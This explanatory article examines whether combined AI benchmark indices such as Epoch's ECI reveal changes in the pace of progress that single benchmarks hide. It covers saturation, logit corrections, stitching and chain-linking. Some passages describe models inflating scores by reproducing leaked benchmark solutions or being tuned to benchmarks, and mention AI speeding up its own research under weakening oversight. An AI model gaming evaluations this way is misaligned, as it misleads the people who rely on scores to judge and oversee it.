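# Do aggregate benchmark suites reveal trend breaks in AI performance that single benchmarks hide?

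## What are benchmark indices and trend breaks?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers, usually from 0 to 100%. A benchmark index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Researchers plot scores and index values against the models' release dates to see how fast AI is progressing. A trend break is a date at which the level or slope of such a series changes by more than noise explains. Since 2025, forecasters and AI companies have increasingly looked for trend breaks in indices rather than in single benchmarks. Combining scores may reveal a change of pace that no single benchmark shows, but it may also blur a real change or make one appear where none happened.

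### Scores, saturation and the frontier

FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems, went from very hard to nearly solved in about a year. The research group Epoch AI assembled the problems and keeps them private apart from two samples. For each problem, a model submits a short program that returns the answer, and it earns one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. By September 2026 the record was 98%, held by GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

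Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that on 12 June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 others, which left 43. If all 19 of those problems had counted right answers as wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored little more than 60% on the old version. Part of the rise from 38% to 98% may therefore come from these changes to the test. OpenAI's role is another possible concern, since the company paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 original problems with their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro did no better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch holds back.

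At 98%, a benchmark is saturated, meaning that leading models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. A model much better at math than GPT-6 Astra could score at most two points higher.

The frontier is the best score any model has reached up to a given date. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 Pro held the record from October 2025 with 150.3 points. GPT-5.1 came out on 13 November with 149.6, which did not change the frontier. Five days later, Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1. A frontier rises in steps and never falls, and it is set by few models because most releases do not break the record.

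### Why researchers merge benchmarks

Each benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. Models too weak for that range all score near zero and models too strong for it all score near the ceiling, so, as Epoch AI explains, a benchmark can only distinguish the models in between. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which consists of competition problems. A moderately better model might not have changed either score much. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91% on the competition problems, and researchers needed FrontierMath's easier tiers, where it scored 27%, to measure further progress in mathematics. Epoch AI, which published these scores, says benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years, so tracking a five-year trend requires several of them.

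The records are also incomplete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, out of a possible 6,802. About four in five scores were missing, even though the study excluded models with three or fewer results. Two models from different years may have no benchmark in common.

Ho and colleagues propose a remedy called stitching, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, just as an examiner can compare two classes that sat different exams if some pupils sat both. The statistical method resembles item response theory (IRT), which jointly estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions.

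The best-known stitched index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI introduced in October 2025 and built from nearly 40 benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary, since Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A slope in points per year therefore means nothing on its own, but if the slope doubles, progress is twice as fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in November 2026, with a score of 174.

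Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks and unreleased models. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the company began publishing it in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the safety and capability report that accompanies the model. In that card, Anthropic (2026) calls it an "internal fork of ECI". AECI values are not comparable with public ECI values.

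The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is easier to picture. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. METR's tasks can saturate too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because few of the tasks were still too hard for the model. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast and were getting harder to measure.

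### Four changes that look like a break

People use "trend break" for at least four kinds of change. Suppose an index has risen by 10 points a year and now stands at 120.

In a level shift, the trend line jumps once and then keeps rising at the same rate as before. This could happen if a lab found a trick that made every model somewhat better but led to no further gains.

In a slope change, the trend line bends without jumping, and progress is faster or slower from then on. The table compares a level shift of 5 points with a slope change from 10 to 20 points a year.

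| Time after the change | No change | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 120 | 125 | 120 |
| 6 months | 125 | 130 | 130 |
| 1 year | 130 | 135 | 140 |
| 3 years | 150 | 155 | 180 |

After six months, the level shift and the slope change give the same value. An observer could then distinguish them only by the models released in between, and there may be two or three. After three years, the two lines are 25 points apart.

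A real series can contain a step and a bend at once. Epoch AI fits one line through the ECI's frontier of ordinary language models and another through that of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The line for ordinary models rises by 6 points a year and the line for reasoning models by 14. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the other, about nine months of progress at the old pace. The two lines therefore describe a step as well as a bend, but the size of the step is rough because each early model's score is uncertain by several points.

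A change in variance alters the spread around the average path but not the path itself. In a sketch, lines for different models or subjects run close together and then fan out. A single score per model hides the spread between subjects. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had a general ECI of 166, but 170 on mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering. (Its general score later became 169. Epoch fits all results together, so new data or a new method can change old scores.) Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than Astra overall but higher in software engineering, at 167.

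A wider spread among models' scores can also look like faster progress, because the frontier is the highest score. Suppose ten models' scores are normally distributed around their average with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten will typically be about 3 points above the average. If the standard deviation doubles to 4 points and the average stays the same, the best will typically be about 6 points above it, so the frontier rises by about 3 points.

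An inflection point is the point on a curve where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, or the reverse. On a typical S-shaped curve, it is halfway up, where the curve is steepest. Journalists and executives often use the term to mean a sudden acceleration, but growth starts to slow at the middle of an S-curve. A benchmark score that goes from floor to ceiling tends to follow such a curve, and it has an inflection point even if the models improve at a steady rate.

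### Why a change of pace matters

One reason to look for trend breaks is that AI may begin to speed up AI research. Better models would then help to build better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers must not let this process happen without human oversight. Outsiders cannot observe it directly, since most of the research happens inside companies, but they can look for its effect on the models. Ho and colleagues offer their stitched scale partly as a way to detect that effect.

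Such a speed-up may already be under way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes its central finding, which is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the explanation.

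A trend break is a signal to start looking for causes, but acceleration alone does not establish the cause. The steeper slope in Epoch's data after September 2024 coincided with a new way of training models, but a large increase in computing power could also steepen a trend.

The other reason is forecasting, because the simplest forecast extends the recent trend and is only as good as the slope it starts from. A forecaster in early 2025 who extended Epoch's line for ordinary models to November 2026 would have predicted an ECI of about 146. The line for reasoning models gives 168 for the same month, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. When the ECI began, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, the two predictions differ by a factor of about 20 in the length of task that a model can complete.

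Even people who follow the data closely make this mistake. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a little because recent doublings might have been faster. By early March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. A single model above the trend line can also lead to the opposite mistake. Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 beat the trend for reasoning models, but that its score is "just one data point".

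The case for watching indices rests on two claims, that an index shows trend breaks that single benchmarks hide and that those breaks are real. Testing the first means comparing the index with its component benchmarks and asking whether a careful reader of those could have found the same break at the same time. The second needs different evidence, because an index's trend can break even if models did not begin to improve faster. Its makers may have added new benchmarks, the method used to stitch benchmarks together may have stretched one part of the scale, or developers may have trained their models for the kinds of task the index contains. Only a measure built in some other way can help rule out these explanations.

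## Why can a single benchmark hide a change of pace?

As models get better, their scores on any one benchmark follow an S-shaped curve, because a score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Epoch AI explains that the score grows in proportion to capability in the middle of the curve. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so if progress speeds up while the best models are there, their scores hardly change.

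### The link between capability and score

Ho and colleagues write the curve as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its steepness. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the score is 50%. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a large α, because models go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them over a short stretch of capability. A mixture of easy and hard questions gives a small α. In practice researchers have to estimate all three quantities from published scores, but for now suppose they are known.

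On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. Suppose that α is 5 and that the best model is at 1.70 when progress speeds up. A year later, the best model would be at 2.05 if the old slope of 0.35 a year had continued, and at 2.39 with the new slope of 0.69. These slopes are close to the ones Ho and colleagues estimate before and after a possible break in 2024. The table gives the scores on three benchmarks.

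| Benchmark | At the break | A year later, old slope | A year later, new slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (D = 1) | 97.1% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Middling (D = 2) | 18% | 56% | 88% |
| Hard (D = 3) | 0.2% | 0.9% | 4.5% |

Only the middling benchmark shows the break clearly, with a gap of 31 points between the two slopes. On the easy benchmark the gap is less than half a point. On the hard one it is 3.6 points, and if the benchmark has 48 problems, as FrontierMath Tier 4 originally did, that means about two correct answers instead of none or one. An observer could easily attribute that difference to luck. The middling benchmark would also soon stop being useful, because its score would reach 99.5% after a second year at the new slope.

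### Steady progress that looks like a break

A single benchmark can just as easily show a change of pace that didn't happen. If capability rises by a steady 0.35 a year, starting from 1.35, the yearly scores on the middling benchmark are 4%, 18%, 56%, 88% and 98%. The gains are 14, 38, 32 and 10 points, so a chart of the scores shows progress speeding up in the second year and slowing sharply in the fourth, although the models improved at the same rate throughout.

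A benchmark score rises at a yearly rate of α × s × (1 − s) times the yearly gain in capability, where s is the current score as a fraction. If capability grows by 0.35 a year, the score rises at a rate of 44 points a year when it is at 50%, but only 8 points a year when it is at 5% or 95%.

The rate peaks at the curve's inflection point, where C equals D. The date of that peak depends on how hard the makers made the benchmark. With the same models improving at the same steady pace, a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.35 would reach its inflection point exactly one year after the middling one. A real trend break in capability, however, would fall on the same date for every benchmark able to register it.

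Ho and colleagues also warn that when several benchmarks saturate in quick succession, progress can seem to be accelerating, though the benchmarks may only have been about equally hard. At the old slope, models would reach any given score on three benchmarks with difficulties of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 within seven months.

Some researchers have found inflection points in capability itself. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves to METR's time horizons and puts the inflection point for base models just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. It projects a second inflection point, for reasoning, in the near future, followed by a plateau. The S-curve fitted the data best of the three shapes tried, but every S-curve eventually levels off, so the projected plateau comes partly from the choice of shape. According to *On the estimation and validity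 of AI time horizons* (2026), METR's chart still showed an exponential rise when its last point, Claude Mythos, was added in May 2026.

### Straightening the curve

If the formula is right, taking the logit of the score removes the distortion. The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)), which under the formula equals α(C − D) and so rises linearly with capability. In the example of steady progress, the logit rises by 1.75 every year. If the pace doubles at a capability of 1.70, the next yearly step is 3.45. The ratio of the two steps is about 2, the same as the ratio of the slopes, and an analyst can calculate it without knowing α or D. In principle, the analyst could detect the break even on the easy and hard benchmarks.

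However, real benchmarks depart from the formula at both low and high scores. Guessing alone scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and wrong answer keys or faulty grading can keep even a perfect model below 100%. The table shows how each flaw affects the logit when progress is steady.

| Capability | Score without flaws | Logit without flaws | Logit with a 25% floor | Logit with a 95% ceiling |
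|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 4% | −3.25 | −0.95 | −3.30 |
| 1.70 | 18% | −1.50 | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| 2.05 | 56% | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| 2.40 | 88% | 2.00 | 2.32 | 1.63 |
| 2.75 | 98% | 3.75 | 4.04 | 2.56 |

The guessing floor makes the second yearly step more than twice the first, which looks like an acceleration. The ceiling makes the last step about half the first, which looks like a slowdown. An analyst can correct for the floor because the number of answer options is known. The ceiling is harder to correct for because nobody knows in advance how many questions are faulty. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports further invalid questions in two benchmarks that other researchers had already cleaned up.

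The ceiling matters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from open-source projects in which hidden tests decide whether a model's fix works. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier error-rate estimate of 5–10%.

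The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 0.35 on the logit scale if the ceiling is 100%, 0.43 if it is 95%, and 1.25 if it is about 84%, as it would be if models could never solve any of the flawed problems. The estimated pace therefore varies by a factor of more than three, which is more than the doubling an analyst might be looking for. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, according to Anthropic's system card, so 84% was not a hard limit. Models must be able to pass many of the flawed problems, either by guessing the unstated requirements or by reproducing published solutions from their training data.

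Sampling error in the capability estimate also grows as scores approach 0% or 100%. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. On a test of that length with an α of 5, one more correct answer at a score of 50% moves the estimate by about four days of progress at the old slope. Going from two wrong answers to one moves it by almost five months, and with no wrong answers the logit is infinite.

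The logistic curve may not be the right one. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted their data about as well. If that were the true shape, a series of models whose scores rose steadily from 10% to 90% would appear on the logit scale to slow down in the middle and then speed up again.

Ho and colleagues also tested how well single benchmarks predict METR's time horizon. The logit of the GPQA Diamond score explained 75% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 85% for their stitched capability scale. The median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified predicted the time horizon worse than guessing the average every time. The logit therefore corrects some benchmarks quite well, but a forecaster may not know which ones until enough models have both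 a benchmark score and a measured time horizon.

### What curves fitted to real scores can tell

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a straight line and two S-shaped curves, the logistic and the Gompertz, to the frontier scores on each of five benchmarks. The logistic curve is symmetrical around its midpoint, while the Gompertz curve is steepest earlier, about 37% of the way from floor to ceiling. Krakauer chose between the three with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how closely a curve fits the data and adds a penalty for extra parameters. Lower values are better, and statisticians usually consider a difference of less than 2 too small to favor one curve over another.

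| Benchmark | Frontier points | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, straight line | Ceiling of the best curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none (line) |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none (line) |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
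| GPQA Diamond (science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

MATH is the only benchmark where one fit is clearly best. On GPQA Diamond, both S-curves fit much better than the straight line but are practically tied, so the location of the inflection point is uncertain. On MMLU and GSM8K, it is unclear whether there is an inflection point at all. The fitted ceilings are also unreliable. The ceiling for HumanEval is 104%, which no model can reach. For GPQA Diamond it is 92%, but Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 96.3%.

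A single benchmark can hide a change of pace in large part because it has few points. Krakauer's data cover 39 models from 2019 to 2025, but a frontier includes only models that set a new record, which leaves seven to ten per benchmark. Fitting a line with one break means estimating at least a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break, and with eight points, a single unusual model can determine all of these estimates.

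Krakauer defines a benchmark's discriminability at a given date as the standard deviation of scores among models released around then. As discriminability approaches zero, the benchmark stops separating models, and Krakauer treats scores above 90% as the range where this happens. A weakness of this definition is that a benchmark on which every model scores zero also has no discriminability. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling. A stagnant benchmark may separate models again once a new training method arrives.

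Akhtar and colleagues compared the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on each of 60 benchmarks with the gap that sampling error might produce. They rated 29 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. This count depends on their debatable choice to replace the number of questions with its square root, which was meant to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. When they used the full number, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula gives benchmarks with more questions a smaller sampling error.

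Saturation can also end a series. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page states that the company no longer runs the benchmark on new models, so its chart cannot show any later speed-up in progress.

### Leaks, targeted training and changed tests

A model may also have seen a benchmark's questions during training, which researchers call contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) estimates that 13.8% of MMLU questions are contaminated under a conservative rule, and 66.7% in the worst-affected subject. A constant amount of contamination would have little effect on a trend, but if questions leak after one generation of models is trained and before the next, they can produce a level shift in scores.

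Memorized answers exaggerate progress most when a benchmark is hard for the model. Suppose a model has memorized 13.8% of the answers to the middling benchmark in the example above. Memorization would raise a score of 4% to 17%, which looks like almost a year of progress, but it would raise a score of 56% only to 62%, which looks like less than two months.

OpenAI found direct signs of such leaks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these tasks required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had added it. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks.

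OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That looks much faster than the six-point gain in six months on SWE-bench Verified, although both test whether a model can change existing software. But in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too, and it withdraws the recommendation. Some of those tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, which can lower scores, while others have tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass, which can raise them.

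Developers can also train for a benchmark without having its questions. Ho and colleagues looked for this by estimating models' capability twice, once from benchmarks that AI labs report and once from benchmarks they don't. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about four months of progress at the old slope. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave similar differences, so the result is weak evidence of targeted training.

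Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a more striking case among reward models, which developers train to rate other models' answers. When an answer key was probably wrong, one reward model still agreed with it 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Skill alone would not explain that gap. Its developers may have accidentally trained it on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or they may have tuned it to the benchmarks, but it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

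Finally, the people running a test may change it. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its version of SWE-bench Verified, including the software that gives models their tools and the limits on how much text they can process, and scores improved significantly. Epoch AI retested key models and left the older results out of its default chart. Combining the old and new results would have shown a jump in February caused by the changes to the test.

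### When one benchmark is enough

A single benchmark can show a change of pace if its questions cover a wide range of difficulty. With an α of 5, the score takes about two and a half years to climb from 10% to 90% at the old slope and 15 months at the new one. With an α of 2, it takes more than six years at the old slope and about three at the new one, which leaves more time to see the change. But the score also moves less each year, so the benchmark may need up to six times as many questions to measure capability equally well.

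Having each model's answer to each question, rather than only its total score, also helps. Land and Bikel used such data for 114 models and almost 21,000 questions to find questions on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to give the official answer, which suggests that the official answer is wrong. Other AI models, rather than human experts, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions to be mislabeled. An analyst can remove such questions and recalculate every model's score on the same cleaned set. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page offers question-level results for 134 models and agents, so this check is possible on at least one widely used coding benchmark.

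The benchmark must also last long enough to record the pace before and after a break. METR's collection of software tasks comes closest to meeting these conditions. It can measure both GPT-4, which has a time horizon of 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, which has one of about 12 hours. It also has a natural unit. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that slopes calculated from benchmark scores are meaningless without one, and most benchmarks have none. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* calls the link to human working time the key idea behind METR's chart. But even this collection had few tasks left that were too hard for Opus 4.6.

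## How are many benchmarks combined, and what does that do to a trend?

Few benchmarks last long enough to record the pace of progress on both sides of a break, so researchers combine several. They can average the scores or put the benchmarks on a common scale by estimating how hard each one is. The two methods handle saturated and newly added benchmarks differently and can give different trends for the same models.

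### Averaging the scores

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average. The current version, 5.0.1, has nine components in four equally weighted categories, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The table gives each component's weight and the best score on it when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 in October.

| Category | Component | Weight | Best score |
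|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (multi-week office projects) | 15% | 1812 Elo |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (workflows across business apps) | 5% | 78% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 5% | 33% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects) | 15% | 46% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 10% | 67% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | 15% | 63% |
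| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (research-level physics) | 10% | 72% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (knowledge and false answers) | 15% | 48, on its own scale |
| General | HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 68% |

AA-Briefcase compares models' work in pairs and turns the results into an Elo rating, as in chess, rather than a percentage. To include this rating in the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so an Elo of 1812 counts as 66%. It freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so later comparisons don't change old values.

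Averaging smooths the S-curves of single benchmarks but doesn't remove them. For example, if three benchmarks have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3 and a steepness of 5, and capability rises by a steady 0.35 a year from 1.35, the average score rises by 9, 14, 12, 9 and 14 points in successive years. The middle benchmark alone is much less steady, gaining 14, 38, 32 and 10 points in the first four years, but an analyst could still mistake the average's second-year gain for an acceleration. The average rises unevenly because of the gaps in difficulty between benchmarks. Its growth slows when the best models score near the maximum on one benchmark but still score low on the next. If the benchmarks were half a unit apart, this unevenness would almost vanish.

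A saturated component also keeps its full weight. Suppose all components rise equally fast, and then those with 30% of the weight reach their ceilings. The index now rises 30% more slowly, even if the models are improving as fast as ever. Its makers can prevent this only by replacing the saturated tests, which causes a different problem.

### Replacing old tests

Artificial Analysis changed its index several times in 2026. In January it removed three benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, VentureBeat reported. The top score was 50 on the new version and 73 on the old one, according to The Decoder. In the company's announcements, the leading model scored 60 in June and 63 in August. In September the company dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated and added two harder tests. It said it had held back earlier updates to keep the index stable while labs were releasing major models. After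 the switch to version 5 in October, the leading model scored 58.

A chart of these values would show AI getting worse twice in ten months. Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model scores, warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

Statistical agencies have the same problem with consumer prices, because shoppers stop buying some goods and start buying others. They usually solve it by chain-linking. In one month, the agency prices both the old and new baskets of goods. If the old index stands at 120 that month, the agency sets the new basket's cost equal to 120 and applies that basket's percentage changes from then on. The makers of a benchmark index can do something similar if they run some models on both the old and new versions.

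For benchmarks, however, the result depends on the method used to link the old and new versions. Suppose models A, B and C set records at six-month intervals. A scores 60 on the old version and 36 on the new one, while B scores 70 and 50. C scores 62 on the new version and has no score on the old one. The table shows three ways to convert C's score to the old scale.

| Method of linking | C on the old scale | Gain from B to C |
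|---|---|---|
| Multiply new scores by 70/50 | 86.8 | 16.8 |
| Add 20 points to new scores | 82.0 | 12.0 |
| Draw a straight line through A and B | 78.6 | 8.6 |

The gain from A to B was 10 points, so the first method shows a strong acceleration and the third a slowdown. Multiplying makes sense for prices, where zero means free and a doubling means the same at any level, but an index value of zero only means that the tests are too hard for the model. The third method is the most defensible because it keeps the proportions of the new version, on which the models gained 14 points and then 12. But it requires a score for an older model on the new tests.

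Even a straight-line formula may not be enough to convert scores between versions of an index. When Artificial Analysis moved from version 4.3 to version 5, the gaps between scores grew by very different factors. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest reasoning settings grew from 20 points to 29, while the same gap for GPT-6.1 Sol doubled from 10 to 20. The leader's advantage over the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download or soon will be able to) grew from 3 points to 12. An analyst would therefore have to stretch the old scale by a factor of about 1.5, 2 or 4, depending on which gap they used to link the versions. The factors differ because the new tests are harder and measure a different mix of skills, so no single formula can convert old scores into new ones.

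The choice of method also affects measured price trends. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, calculated how fast the price of using AI models was falling. The method that agencies apply to software, which compares each product with itself a month later, gave about 10% a year. Comparing models of equal capability instead gave about 52%.

The cleanest solution is to run all the old models on the new tests, but this is expensive, and developers withdraw old models. Version 5 covered only the newest models, according to Globaia, a website that had used the index to chart the AI race since 2023. Globaia switched to the ECI in November 2026. Artificial Analysis now offers a second index, the Progress Index, for comparisons over time. The company's *AI Trends* page describes it as an item response theory estimate across the company's evaluations, so its method is similar to the ECI's.

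### Stitching benchmarks together

In the smallest example of stitching, model A was tested only on an easy benchmark, model C only on a hard one, and model B on both.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | – | 50% |

Suppose scores follow the S-curve σ(α(C − D)), with steepness α = 1 for both benchmarks and difficulty D = 0 for the easy one. Model A scored 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty of 0. Model B's 88% on the easy benchmark has a logit of about 2, so its capability is about 2. Its 12% on the hard benchmark has a logit of about −2, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2 units higher, at about 4. Model C scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also about 4. Models A and C have the same raw score, but model C is about 4 units more capable, and the formula predicts that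 it would score 98% on the easy benchmark.

One connecting model is not enough to confirm that the two benchmarks are equally steep. If the hard one had a steepness of 2 instead of 1, its difficulty would be 3 and C would be at 3. If A, B and C came out a year apart, progress was steady at 2 units a year with a steepness of 1, but slowed from 2 units a year to 1 with a steepness of 2. A second connecting model would show which steepness is right. If it scored 95% on the easy benchmark, it would be at about 3, and its score on the hard benchmark would be 27% with a steepness of 1 and 50% with a steepness of 2.

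An error in the link between two benchmarks affects every estimate that depends on that link. Suppose B had scored 27% on the hard benchmark instead of 12%, perhaps because its training happened to include similar tasks. With a steepness of 1, the hard benchmark and C would both be placed at 3. Every later model with scores only on the hard benchmark would be placed one unit too low, and a chart would show a level shift that never happened. Such errors are smaller when more models connect the benchmarks, which is why Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores. When they required less overlap, their capability estimates stayed similar overall, but more models came out implausibly high or low.

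Their full calculation solves the same puzzle for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. Each model has an unknown capability, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty and steepness, which makes 255 unknowns for 1,324 scores. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted scores. The researchers also add a small penalty for large values of the unknowns, known as regularization. Without it, the estimated difficulty of a benchmark on which every model scored zero could be infinite.

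The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding the same number to all capabilities and difficulties changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every steepness. Ho and colleagues therefore chose WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning benchmark from 2019, as an anchor and fixed its difficulty at 0 and its steepness at 1, which leaves 253 unknowns. A different anchor would shift or stretch the whole series, but it would multiply the slopes before and after a break by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. The penalty can make a slight difference, but the estimates changed very little when Ho and colleagues tried other anchors.

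The calculation does not use release dates, so a bend in the stitched series does not come from an assumed trend over time. The method can still distort the scale. For example, Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them yet.

Epoch AI has since changed its method for the ECI, which now uses 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. Its *Methodology* explains that Epoch AI has replaced least squares with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability and difficulty. Epoch AI now makes the difficulties add up to zero and fixes the average steepness instead of relying on one anchor benchmark, then converts the results to the ECI's usual scale. The two models that fix this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no error bars, and every other model's interval describes its position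 relative to them. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

The new model also lets each benchmark have its own noise level. Its formulas imply that a score of 98% should count for roughly a thirteenth as much as a score of 50% on the same benchmark. A benchmark therefore loses influence as the leading AI models saturate it, whereas in a plain average it would keep its full weight until someone removed it.

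Adding benchmarks also distorts the ECI less than it would a plain average. Bogaart and colleagues reported in July 2026 that Epoch AI had just added seven. In a plain average, seven harder tests would have pulled the scores down. For the ECI, Epoch AI estimates how hard the new tests are from models with scores on both old and new ones, and refits everything together. Since a refit can change old values, an analyst should compare slopes only within the same edition of the index.

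### Whole benchmarks or single questions

Classical item response theory works with individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used one average score per benchmark. They wanted to cover as many tasks as possible, and many benchmarks have no public question-level results.

As a result, MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions count as a single score, and so do the few dozen problems of a small benchmark. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and reporting them separately would roughly double its influence on the index, even though no model's answers had changed. With question-level data, the split would change nothing, but large benchmarks would dominate unless the analyst limited their weight.

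An average can also hide the structure of a test. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions have a difficulty of 0 and the other half a difficulty of 4, each with a steepness of 3. As a model's capability rises from 1 to 3, its total score rises only from 48% to 52%, so it appears to have barely improved. Question-level results would show that the model could already answer almost all of the easy half and was only starting to answer the hard half. They can also show whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. The research institute Ai2 released a tool for this in September 2026, and its *BenchMIRT* announcement describes how the tool audits benchmarks question by question.

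### How much noise does merging remove?

A main reason to merge scores is that errors partly cancel. One benchmark may happen to contain questions that suit a model, and another may contain questions that don't. If each of n scores has a noise variance of s² and the noise in any two scores has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

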